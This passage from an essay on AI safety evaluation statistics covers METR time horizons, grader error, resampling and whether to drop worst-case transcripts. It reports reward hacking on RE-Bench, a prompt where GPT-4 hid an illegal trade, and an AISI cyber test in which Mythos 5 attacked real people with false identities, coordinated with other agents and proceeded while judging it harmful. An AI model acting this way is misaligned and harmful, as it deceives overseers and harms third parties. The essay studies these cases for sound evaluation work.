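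*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>).

Here *h* is the time horizon and *β* is the slope, which determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. METR estimates both separately for each model.

The tasks are 66 very short ones from SWAA, 157 from HCAST and five from RE-Bench. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also changed or removed tasks with confusing instructions, scoring errors or easy opportunities for reward hacking, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. METR removed tasks because of these faults, not to test how much its estimates depended on particular tasks.

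### Excluding the public tasks

The instructions and solutions for 34 of the tasks, including all five from RE-Bench, are public. A model might have seen them in training, so in a March 2026 note METR recalculated the horizons without those tasks. For most models, the 50% horizon changed by no more than 5% to 10%, and some horizons rose. The horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, then the longest METR had measured, fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

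METR traced the drop by comparing Claude Opus 4.6 with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, on the public tasks that Opus 4.5 had failed at least once.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: NanoGPT chat training | 0% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: Rust code contests | 25% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: small scaling law | 25% | 86% |
| RE-Bench: fix embedding | 50% | 100% |
| HCAST: symbolic regression, level 2 | 0% | 83% |
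| HCAST: local research | 0% | 0% |

Nearly all the improvement came from RE-Bench, the collection on which METR had caught o3 cheating most often, but METR considered these high scores legitimate. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. These tasks involve improving a program's performance, which Claude Opus 4.6 seems to be good at in general. METR's explanation is that a few tasks can have a large effect.

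METR chose which tasks to remove by whether they were public, while the leaderboard researchers searched for the most damaging removals. Whether a task was public had nothing to do with how well Claude Opus 4.6 performed on it, so the 40% drop is more worrying than an equal drop found by searching. There was still some selection, because METR examined about 20 models and Claude Opus 4.6 changed the most.

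### Why better results can lower the horizon

METR also replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 hours.

This happened because METR uses one slope for the whole curve. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there greatly worsen its fit. One failure reduces the log-likelihood, the measure of fit that METR maximises, by 6.9 if the curve gives that failure a probability of one in 1,000, but by only 2.3 if the probability is one in ten. Failures on easy tasks therefore flatten the best-fitting curve, and removing them makes it steeper.

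METR also reports a horizon for 80% success, which rose from about 70 minutes to just over two hours when it made this change. These figures imply slopes of roughly 0.6 and 0.9, which give the following predictions.

| Task length | Predicted success, real results | Predicted success, no failures under 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 96% |
| 2 hours | 74% | 80% |
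| 8 hours | 56% | 53% |
| 20 hours | 42% | 32% |

The results on longer tasks stayed the same, so the new curve still has to pass close to them. It pivots at around five hours, rising for shorter tasks and falling for longer ones, and now crosses 50% at nine hours instead of 12. METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours; many such tasks would have held the right-hand end of the curve in place. Only Claude Opus 4.6's horizon dropped substantially, probably because it was the closest to the length of the longest available tasks.

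A mistake in METR's own software had a similar effect. Until March 2026, its fitting procedure included a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

This model's long horizon depends on its successes on the longest tasks, as the RE-Bench results show, but also on a few failures on tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. An evaluator trying to explain the horizon would naturally start with the longest tasks and could miss those failures.

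### Task families and resampling

The tasks fall into about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks. To keep large families from dominating, METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 20 therefore counts about 4.5 times as much as a family of one. The design effect would give this family the same reduction if the correlation within it were about 0.18. Dropping the weights changes the horizons by less than 10%, and so does leaving out the SWAA tasks.

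METR's confidence intervals also account for task families. Its bootstrap draws families at random, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. The resulting intervals are wide. A January 2026 METR post on the method's limits gives Claude Opus 4.5 an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The intervals typically extend by a factor of about two in each direction, so the drop from 12 hours to seven for Claude Opus 4.6 is within the usual uncertainty.

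The bootstrap can still understate how much the estimate depends on RE-Bench. The five RE-Bench tasks in METR's comparison have separate family names, which suggests each is its own family. With 80 families, a resampled dataset omits any particular family about 37% of the time, but omits all five of these only about 0.6% of the time. If a model's skill at optimisation makes it succeed on all five, they behave more like one family than five, and METR's intervals are too narrow.

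METR also removed families to compare different shapes of curve. It fitted each curve without a model's attempts at one family, used the curve to predict those attempts, and repeated this for every family. Leaving out whole families avoids testing a curve on near-copies of tasks it was fitted to. The most accurate predictions came from a curve with the same slope for every model, which gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes. Estimating a separate slope for this model adds more than three and a half hours to its horizon and makes the predictions slightly worse.

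METR's note gives the prediction errors from this exercise but not each model's horizon with each family removed. Publishing those 80 horizons per model would take little extra work and would show which other families affect the horizon as much as the RE-Bench tasks do.

### The trend is more robust than any single horizon

METR considers the rate of progress more important than any model's exact horizon. Multiplying every model's horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time. If only the newest model's horizon changes, the end of the trend shifts, but with horizons doubling every four months, a 40% reduction amounts to only about three months of progress.

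Later studies also found that individual time horizons are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the human completion times, which METR's curve treats as exact. Varying the assumptions about these times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The study is a blog post whose author used AI to write nearly all the code, so it needs independent checking. It also did not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that could make the doubling time itself wrong.

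In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions METR's assumption that every doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Using results from 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian found that difficulty hardly increased between two and 30 minutes but rose steadily elsewhere. Progress from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's more flexible curve relating difficulty to task length predicted results better. It might also reduce the influence of failures on short tasks, because it doesn't assume that success rates fall at the same rate across all task lengths.

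More long tasks would help constrain the curve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, partly does this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended work. The lengths of the new tasks are estimates, though, and METR found in March that its estimates were often off by a factor of two or more, and about a fifth of them by more than a factor of four.

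### What carries over to failure rates

Removing two outputs can reverse a comparison between two models while barely changing either model's failure rate, just as removing two votes changed the Chatbot Arena ranking. If one model fails 30 times in 1,000 outputs and another fails 31 times, removing two of the second model's failures makes it look safer than the first, so a developer's claim to have the lowest failure rate could depend on two outputs.

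The strange effect of METR's slope doesn't occur with a plain failure rate, because replacing a failure with a success always lowers the rate, and by the same amount on an easy prompt as on a hard one. The effect can occur if evaluators fit a curve to failures. Suppose they test conversations of up to 40 turns and extrapolate to 200. A few failures in the shortest conversations could flatten the curve and lower the predicted failure rate at 200 turns, so a model that behaved worse in the test would appear safer in long conversations.

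The RE-Bench result is more directly relevant. Removing five of 228 equally weighted tasks can change a plain average by at most about two percentage points. That hardly matters for a model that passes 60% of its tasks, but if a model fails only 2% of them, those five tasks could account for all of its failures.

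## Checking whether the worst cases are real

When a few prompts account for most of the failures, evaluators can examine each one closely. The grader or the test may have been wrong, or the model may have failed by chance on a request it nearly always handles well. If the weakness is real, it may depend on the exact wording or extend to the whole subject. Five checks help distinguish these explanations.

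| Check | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Read the transcript | The response is harmless, or bad in some other way | Error in the grading or in the definition of failure |
| Grade it again without the first verdict | The second grader disagrees | Grader error, or a borderline case |
| Inspect the environment | A tool, file or instruction was faulty | Error in the test |
| Sample the same prompt again | The failure rarely recurs | Chance event |
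| | The failure often recurs | Real weakness of unknown breadth |
| Test paraphrases | Only the original wording fails | Weakness tied to exact wording |
| | Most paraphrases fail | General weakness |

The order matters, because a broken file or a confused grader can produce the same false failure every time evaluators repeat the prompt.

### Reading the transcript

Reading the failed responses shows what kinds of failure are included in the rate. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave four models 90 prompts from 18 categories of risk, 100 times each at temperature zero. A language model graded the responses, and anything other than a safe, coherent answer counted as a failure. The comparison between two of the models, GPT-OSS-20B (an open model from OpenAI) and Gemma 3N E4B (a small one from Google), depends heavily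 on how failure is defined.

| What counts as a failure | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N E4B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 1.3% | 5.4% | 4.2 |
| Harmful content, or no explicit refusal | 1.7% | 19.5% | 11.4 |
| Either of these, or incoherent text | 7.8% | 19.5% | 2.5 |

Under the broadest definition of failure, most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures were gibberish, while most of Gemma's neither gave directly harmful help nor explicitly refused. An evaluator who removed GPT-OSS-20B's worst prompts might therefore learn which prompts make the model produce gibberish, but little about when it is dangerous.

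Someone checking an agent's worst cases needs to see its full instructions as well as its actions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that nobody can judge whether an agent cheated without knowing what it was told. They also note that people can easily confirm a rare, obvious event such as a deleted database. An automated search for such events should therefore aim to miss as few as possible, even if it raises some false alarms.

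### Grader errors when failures are rare

Those false alarms can outnumber the real failures. Suppose 5 of 1,000 transcripts show real failures, and the grader catches 90% of real failures (its sensitivity) but wrongly flags 1% of clean transcripts. On average, it will flag 4.5 of the 5 real failures and about 10 of the 995 clean transcripts, so only about a third of the roughly 14 flagged transcripts are real failures. The measured failure rate is 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate of 0.5%, so the model would appear to exceed a 1% threshold when its true rate is below it.

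The same grader would do well if failures were common. With 300 real failures in 1,000 transcripts, 97% of its flags would be correct.

Many graders are less accurate than this. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built scanners, which are language models that search transcripts for faults in the test itself, and compared the results with people's grades. When GPT-5.4 looked for broken tools, it caught 74% of the cases that people had identified and correctly passed 89% of the other transcripts. The paper's figures imply that only about one in six of its flags was right.

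If evaluators know the grader's error rates, they can estimate the true failure rate *θ* from the flagged rate *p*. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

*θ* = (*p* + *q*<sub>0</sub> − 1)/(*q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1).

Here *q*<sub>1</sub> is the sensitivity and *q*<sub>0</sub> is the specificity, the share of clean transcripts that the grader correctly passes. In the example, the formula gives 0.00445/0.89 = 0.5%, which is the true rate.

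The correction matters most at low rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether reviewers of scientific papers had made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. With those values, the formula reduces a flagged rate of 5% to about 2% but leaves a flagged rate of 20% almost unchanged.

The correction is also least reliable when failure rates are low. If the grader in the example wrongly flagged 1.5% of clean transcripts instead of 1%, the same 14 flags would give a negative corrected rate. Evaluators who tested the grader on 300 clean transcripts and found three false flags would have a 95% confidence interval for the false-flag rate from about 0.2% to 2.9%, which is too wide to tell 1% from 1.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides code that calculates a confidence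 interval for the corrected rate, which would at least show how uncertain it is.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the denominator is small. In Mohl and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked for broken tools with a sensitivity of 0.17 and a specificity of 0.92, which would make the denominator 0.09. A one-point error in the flagged percentage would then become an 11-point error in the corrected one. When failures are rare, evaluators will usually do better to read all 14 flagged transcripts than to correct the total by formula.

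### Grading again without the first verdict

A grader rechecking a transcript may look for reasons to agree if they know that the first grader flagged it. Evaluators should hide the first grader's verdict and mix flagged transcripts with passes so that the second grader cannot guess it. When Kirgis and colleagues rechecked τ-Bench Airline, a test of customer-service agents, they gave language models the instructions, the transcript and the reference answer, but not the result the benchmark had recorded. Mohl and colleagues let their human reviewers see the scanners' output on the final test transcripts, so their figures may overstate how well the scanners agree with people.

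The second grader should also be a different model or a person, because using the same model again catches only its random errors. In Larsen's study of refusals, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave different labels to 3.6% of pairs of identical responses from Qwen 2.5 7B. When Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B both labelled about 35,000 responses as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, their labels differed on 10.9%. They differed much more often on the failures. Of the 2,915 responses that Haiku labelled as full compliance, Llama gave the same label to only 1,417 and labelled 940 as refusals. Larsen had no human labels, so we don't know which grader was right about those 940.

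Agreement between two model graders is weaker evidence than it looks, because graders often share a misunderstanding. If two graders with the error rates in the earlier example made mistakes independently, both would flag about four of the five real failures and almost none of the clean transcripts. But Mohl and colleagues' two scanners wrongly flagged nearly every transcript from CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can exploit security holes. The scanners were looking for agents that had obtained information they shouldn't have, but obtaining such information is part of the task in CVE-Bench. A person who understands the test should therefore settle the cases that affect the conclusion.

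### Faults in the test

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) classifies defects into categories that evaluators can use as a checklist. These include errors in the reference answer, flaws in the grading script, and problems in the environment such as missing software, wrong file paths and too little computing power.

Such defects can be common even in popular tests. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline. Nine were inconsistent with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. Mohl and colleagues found that one of its tasks asked for the colour of a line and marked "light blue" wrong because the expected answer was "blue".

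Some faults can make a model's measured failure rate too low. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes an agent that came with the original version of τ-Bench and whose worked examples included actual test questions. The researchers noticed this only after they had finished evaluating the agent.

A safety failure can be real even when the test environment is faulty. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records because the test designers put them in a folder labelled "temporary". The designers made a mistake, but real companies mislabel folders too. Evaluators should correct the label and run the task again. If the agent no longer deletes anything, they should keep the transcript and report that the agent relies too heavily on labels.

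### Sampling the same prompt again

The prompts that fail most in one run will usually fail less in the next, even if the model hasn't changed. This regression to the mean happens because each prompt's result is partly luck, and choosing the worst prompts selects those that had bad luck. In the earlier simulation, where every prompt had a 3% elicitation probability, the three worst prompts had about six failures in 30 samples. Another 30 samples from the same prompts would produce about one.

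Real prompts differ from one another, so the drop is usually smaller. The expected failure rate on fresh samples is approximately

*w* × (the prompt's measured rate) + (1 − *w*) × (the overall rate), with *w* = *nρ*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of samples per prompt and *ρ* measures how alike the outputs for one prompt are, as in the design effect. With ten samples and *ρ* = 0.1, *w* is 0.53. If the overall rate is 3%, a prompt that failed five times in ten should therefore fail about 28% of the time when evaluators sample it again. If it failed 50 times in 100, *w* is 0.92 and the expected rate is 46%. In the concentrated evaluation, every prompt either always failed or never did, so *ρ* is 1 and the formula predicts no drop.

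Evaluators should use only fresh samples to estimate the probability that a flagged prompt elicits a failure. If a prompt failed five times in the original ten samples and three times in ten new ones, the new samples give an unbiased estimate of 30%. Pooling all 20 would give 40%, but that estimate is biased upward because the prompt was flagged for its failures in the original ten.

Ten clean repeats are not enough to dismiss a failure as a fluke. A prompt that elicits a failure a quarter of the time would produce ten clean responses in a row about 6% of the time. After 100 clean repeats, the 95% upper confidence limit on the elicitation probability is about 3%. A failure that occurs only occasionally is still real. If users send a prompt with a 1% elicitation probability 100,000 times, they will receive about 1,000 bad responses.

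Larsen measured how often a single response would mislead an evaluator. Llama 3.1 8B answered each harmful request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. In the study's October 2026 revision, a single response matched the most common label for its prompt 92.5% of the time, and the majority label from three responses matched it 95.1% of the time. When Larsen analysed each temperature separately, a single response matched the most common of the five labels 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1.0.

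These figures come from one small model, and a response can match a prompt's most common label even when the prompt sometimes causes failures. If a prompt produces three harmful answers and 17 refusals, its most common label is "refusal", so an evaluator who sampled one refusal would record a match but miss the problem. Across all four models in the study, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label over the 20 responses.

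Broadwater's results seem to show a much larger benefit from repetition, but the short and long tests probably differed in something besides the number of samples, such as how the responses were graded. With three samples per prompt, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B had almost equal safety scores of 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. With 100 samples of the same prompts, their failure rates were 7.8% and 19.5%. The short test gave half marks to a response that was not harmful but didn't explicitly refuse, and scoring the long test the same way gives about 0.92 and 0.88. An average over three samples per prompt has the same expected value as an average over 100, and chance is very unlikely to explain gaps this large between the two tests. The study is therefore better evidence that definitions matter than that short tests make models look safer on average. Repetition is still necessary for finding prompts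 that fail only occasionally.

### Testing paraphrases

Resampling the same prompt cannot show whether the model would also fail if the request were worded differently. The Aithos Foundation, which studies the reliability of AI decisions, tested this in *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*. It started with a prompt that researchers published in November 2023, in which an AI assistant is asked to help with insider trading. GPT-4 had often made the illegal trade and then hidden the reason. Aithos wrote 200 variants with the same meaning, 50 in each of four length classes, and ran every prompt 100 times on each model. The results differed widely among three of the models.

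| Model | Published prompt | Much shorter variants | Variants of similar length | Much longer variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 | about 31% | about 0% | similar to the published prompt | very low |
| Llama 3.3 | over 85% | near 0% | high but variable | high but variable |

Aithos describes the results for Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 as blind spots centred on the published prompt, which is too narrow at least for Llama 3.3, because it also failed often on much longer variants. Qwen 3 failed about as often on variants of similar length as on the original, so its weakness isn't tied to the exact wording either. The failures may depend on the details that put pressure on the model rather than on length itself, because a much shorter version has less room for those details. Evaluators could test this by removing the details one at a time while keeping the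 length the same.

Aithos suspects that the published prompt entered the training data of both models and made them more likely to fail on it. But Claude Haiku 3 also failed most on the published prompt and variants of similar length, and Aithos says that this model should not have had access to the prompt. For such models, Aithos's explanation is that the original wording happens to be unusually good at producing the behaviour. This could explain the newer models' results too. Researchers tend to publish prompts that work, and rewording an unusually effective prompt will usually make it less effective, which is another case of regression to the mean, across wordings instead of samples.

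Evaluators should write all their paraphrases before testing any of them, and run each one several times. Suppose the model fails 85% of the time on the original prompt and an average of 10% of the time on the paraphrases. The 10% figure is probably closer to what ordinary users would experience, since few of them would type the original text, but the 85% figure matters if attackers can find that text and copy it.

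### Checking the passes too

If evaluators check only the failures, their corrections can only lower the failure rate. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of failing on each of 1,000 prompts, and evaluators run each prompt once. About 30 fail. If the evaluators rerun those 30 and count only the ones that fail again, about one will remain, and the reported rate will fall from 3% to 0.1%. Rerunning the other 970 would have produced about 29 new failures.

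The τ-Bench results may have the same bias. Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks on which agents almost never succeeded and on which more capable agents did relatively badly. Leaving out the 25 faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent could be expected to pass five times in a row from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that the share was only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so the faults they found had almost no effect except to lower scores. The benchmark may have had few faults that raised scores, but a search that began with the tasks agents nearly always passed would have been a better way to find out. METR's search for reward hacking was one-sided in the opposite direction, because it began with unusually high scores.

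Evaluators should therefore put a sample of passes through the same checks as the failures, with the same grading rules and the same number of repeats. Some passes will be errors, such as when an agent could not have leaked anything by email because its email tool was broken. Others will be failures that the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that an automated judge of agents that handle customer transactions detected only about a fifth of the failure patterns. It concludes that a near-zero flagged rate from such a judge is no evidence about the true rate. If the grader in the earlier example had a sensitivity of 20%, it would flag one of the five real failures. Evaluators who then read every flagged transcript, but no passes, would report a failure rate of 0.1% instead of 0.5%.

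Finding rare failures among the passes requires reading many transcripts. Mohl and colleagues calculate that if readers catch 80% of problems, reading about 75 transcripts without finding one is enough to rule out a problem rate of 5% or more. Under the same assumption, ruling out a rate of 1% or more would take about 375 transcripts.

To limit the reading, Mohl and colleagues aimed to read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, and weighted each one by the number of transcripts it represented. In the earlier example, evaluators could read all 14 flagged transcripts and 100 of the 986 passes. If they found one failure among those 100, it would count as about ten, and the estimated failure rate would rise from about 0.45% to 1.4%. When an estimate depends this much on one transcript, there is a good reason to read more passes before reporting it. Evaluators can sample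 more heavily where missed failures are more likely, such as among passes from prompts that failed on other attempts, as long as they give those transcripts less weight to offset their higher chance of selection.

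## Whether it is right to remove the cases that matter most

In some extreme cases, checks confirm that the grader was right, the test environment worked, and the model fails again on fresh samples. Hardly anyone objects when evaluators calculate the failure rate without these cases to see how much the cases affect it. People disagree about whether to leave them out of the rate that evaluators publish or that a developer uses to decide whether to release the model.

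### Arguments for removal

Removing cases as a diagnostic shows which cases a conclusion depends on, and so which missing data would have changed it. Broderick and colleagues point out that surveys always lose a few people, because interviewers can't find them or their answers get garbled, and that researchers can't safely assume these losses are random. Agent evaluations also lose data when a run crashes or reaches its time limit, and long, strange runs are probably the most likely to be lost. If the three bad prompts in the concentrated evaluation had crashed every time, the evaluators would have reported a failure rate of 0%. This risk justifies running the test, but not dropping the three prompts from the results.

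A conclusion that depends on three prompts may not hold for other prompts. The rate among real users could be higher or lower than 3%, so this dependence justifies a wider range around 3%, not a new estimate of 0%. Broderick and colleagues advise keeping results that fail their test, and they don't yet recommend changing standard estimation methods because of the test.

The most persuasive argument for removing extreme cases is that typical and extreme behaviour are separate quantities, and a single average may describe neither. Suppose a company wants to know how much an agent's small invoice mistakes will cost. One run in which the agent wiped the accounts would dominate the average loss but provide no information about those mistakes. Evaluators can reasonably leave that run out of the figure for small mistakes if they report it in a separate figure, because no result is then lost. The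 argument fails if they omit the second figure, or if they move it to an appendix and make the first the headline.

### One severe failure in 1,000 transcripts

Suppose graders score 1,000 transcripts for severity, giving 970 clean transcripts a 0, 29 minor failures a 1 and one severe failure a 1,000. The mean severity is 1.029. Without the severe case it is 0.029, about 35 times lower. If the decision threshold is 0.1, the removal count is one, because removing that single case moves the mean below the threshold.

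The exact score for the severe case makes little difference to this conclusion. The mean is above 0.1 whenever that score is above 71, so it exceeds the threshold whether graders give the case 500 or 5,000. Uncertainty about how often the severe failure happens matters more. One occurrence in 1,000 transcripts gives a 95% confidence interval for its rate of about 0.0025% to 0.56%. If minor failures stay at 29 per 1,000, the mean severity is 0.054 at the bottom of that range and 5.6 at the top.

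The threshold of 0.1 lies inside the range, so this evaluation can't show whether the model is above or below it. An evaluator who removes the severe case because it is poorly measured gets 0.029, which looks like a clear pass even though the evaluation hasn't established one. The objection to 1.029 was sound, but it also applies to 0.029, because an evaluator who uses that figure is assuming that the severe failure never happens.

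One statistical argument for the lower number is that it is more stable. Suppose the true rate of severe failures is one in 10,000 and the true mean severity is therefore about 0.129. About 90% of evaluations with 1,000 transcripts would contain no severe failure and give a mean of roughly 0.029. Most of the others would contain one and give a mean of 1.029, about eight times too high. Evaluators who always kept severe cases would have a typical error (root mean square) of about 0.32, compared with 0.10 for those who always dropped them. Dropping them gives the smaller error only when the true rate is below one in 1,000.

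This defence usually fails for release decisions, where underestimating the failure rate is worse than overestimating it because a catastrophe does more harm than an unnecessary delay. Always dropping severe cases also gives 0.029 whether severe failures happen once in 1,000 runs or once in a billion, so nobody could use the result to decide anything about severe failures.

### Selecting cases by their outcome

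If evaluators remove the cases that turned out worst, the estimate can only fall. Trimming is safer for other kinds of measurement. A surveyor who measures a field 20 times can drop the longest and shortest results, because errors in the two directions tend to cancel out. With harm scores, clean transcripts all score zero, so evaluators have no unusually good results to drop along with the unusually bad ones.

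Dropping each model's three worst prompts can be unfair even if the same rule applies to every model. It barely changes the failure rate in the scattered evaluation but eliminates it in the concentrated one. A developer who knew the rule could exploit it by training away the common minor failures and leaving a few prompts on which the model always fails.

Developers also benefit from lower failure rates, which can bias them when they apply a rule case by case. A company with a release date can usually find a reason why its worst transcript was unrepresentative, and sometimes the reason will be correct. But it has no motive to look for similar faults in its clean transcripts. Researchers who build a reputation by finding dangerous behaviour are tempted to do the opposite, publicising one alarming transcript out of 1,000 and saying little about the rest. Neither group should choose the rule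 after seeing the results.

One weakness of the argument that most of the expected harm lies in the extremes is that the severe harm usually didn't happen in the test. A score of 1,000 is a grader's guess about what would have followed if nobody had stopped the agent, and a vivid transcript can lead the grader to guess too high. But a grader who gives a low score also has to justify it by explaining what would have stopped the harm in real use, and removing the transcript skips that step.

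### The worst run in a cyber test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models on simulated hacking challenges. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took outside the test, on the open internet, some against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

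Based on the published totals, Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two actions, both in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

Removing the worst run lowers the share for Mythos 5 from 9 runs in 43 to 8 in 42, or 19.0%, so the conclusion that this model often went beyond the test doesn't depend on its worst run. Removing Mythos 5 altogether would leave one run in 79, or 1.3%, so any statement about how "AI agents" behave in this test depends mainly on one model. The five models with no recorded actions had only 44 runs between them, so their average rate could still be as high as about 7%.

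The number of actions is a less useful measure than the number of runs. Each of the nine Mythos 5 runs had at least one action, so the worst run could have had at most nine of their 17 actions. Removing that run would leave between 10 and 17 of the 19 actions across all models. AISI says the 19 actions came primarily from "a single sustained line of activity by one agent", but nine is less than half of 19. If most of the actions did belong to one line of activity, it must have continued across more than one run.

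That is possible, because the runs were not fully separate. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that some of this sharing happened in a different run from the most serious one. Some of the later runs might have stayed within the test if the earlier ones had left nothing behind. To find out how much the count depends on one chain of events, AISI would have to remove all the linked runs together, as evaluators do with a scenario family. Removing them would probably not bring the count to zero, since iTnews also reports that four Mythos 5 runs independently made their own tools reachable from the internet. At least three of those four would remain after removing any single run.

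The most serious conduct occurred in one of 43 runs, or 2.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06% to 12%, which is too uncertain to establish how often it would happen. As in the severity example, the most important case has the least data. Removing the worst run would show that less serious actions were common even without it, but would also remove the only evidence in these 122 runs of how far the model might go.

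### What the worst run revealed

AISI and Anthropic studied the run instead of setting it aside. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the task many times from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. From that point, the attack was repeatable and depended heavily on which model was running.

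The 83% applies only to the replays, which by design started at a point where things had begun to go wrong. The overall rate also depends on how often Mythos 5 reaches a similar point. If it does so in one run out of 50, the overall rate is under 2%, and if it does so in one out of 1,000, the rate is under 0.1%. Replays take little compute and are useful for learning what happens after that point, but complete new runs are needed to measure how often the model reaches it.

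AISI's follow-up experiments weaken one possible reason for excluding the run, that the agent mistook a real project for part of the exercise. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that AISI gave the model a summary of its earlier actions and repeatedly edited it to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall. When researchers asked whether going ahead would be harmful, the model often said yes and went ahead anyway. In other cases it concluded, against the evidence, that the target was simulated. A clearer instruction would probably not have prevented the run, so it is hard to blame the run on an ambiguous test.

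Another possible reason to remove the cases is that the conditions were unrealistic. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" in those conditions. Anthropic said its own systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

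Both points matter for predicting what would happen in ordinary use, but they apply to all 122 runs, including the 112 in which the agents stayed within the test's limits. The evaluators therefore can't justify dropping the worst run while keeping the clean ones. If the test conditions make the results irrelevant to deployment, the evaluators need a new test with the filters on.

Evidence from outside the dataset also counts against treating AISI's worst run as a one-off. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* covered AISI's disclosure together with one from OpenAI. In OpenAI's case, the testing company Irregular had found that models given internet access by mistake broke into a real website that shared its name with a fictional company in the test. Different evaluators had therefore seen models attack real targets in separate tests.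 These cases don't provide a rate, because nobody has counted all the tests in which nothing happened, but an evaluator who deleted AISI's worst run would have removed one of several similar cases.

### How other fields treat outliers

Researchers in other fields have argued about extreme values for much longer, without settling on a method. Leys et al. (2019), in *How to Classify, Detect, and Manage Univariate and Multivariate Outliers*, describe a review of 46 methodological sources and 232 articles about organisations (Aguinis, Gottfredson and Joo, 2013), which found 14 definitions of an outlier, 39 ways to detect one and 20 ways to deal with it. If every detection method could be paired with every treatment, there would be 780 combinations. An analyst who tried a few dozen of them could probably find one that gave the answer they wanted, so Leys et al. urge researchers to register their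 rules for outliers in advance.

Aguinis and colleagues divide outliers into three kinds. Error outliers come from mistakes, such as a wrongly recorded value or a person who doesn't belong to the group under study, and researchers should correct or remove them. Interesting outliers are accurate and may contain something new, so researchers should study them. Influential outliers are accurate values that change the conclusion, and researchers should report results both with and without them. AISI's worst run is interesting, and it is also influential for any estimate of severity, so this scheme doesn't support deleting it without comment.

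Drug regulators are stricter about outliers. ICH E9, an international guideline on statistics in clinical trials that the FDA issues as guidance in the US, says that the statistical definition of an outlier is partly arbitrary, and that calling a value an outlier is most convincing when there is a medical reason as well as a statistical one. Any planned procedure for handling outliers must not favour one treatment group in advance. If the researchers planned no procedure, the guideline says they should do one analysis with the actual values and at least one that removes or reduces the effect of the outliers, then discuss how the results differ.

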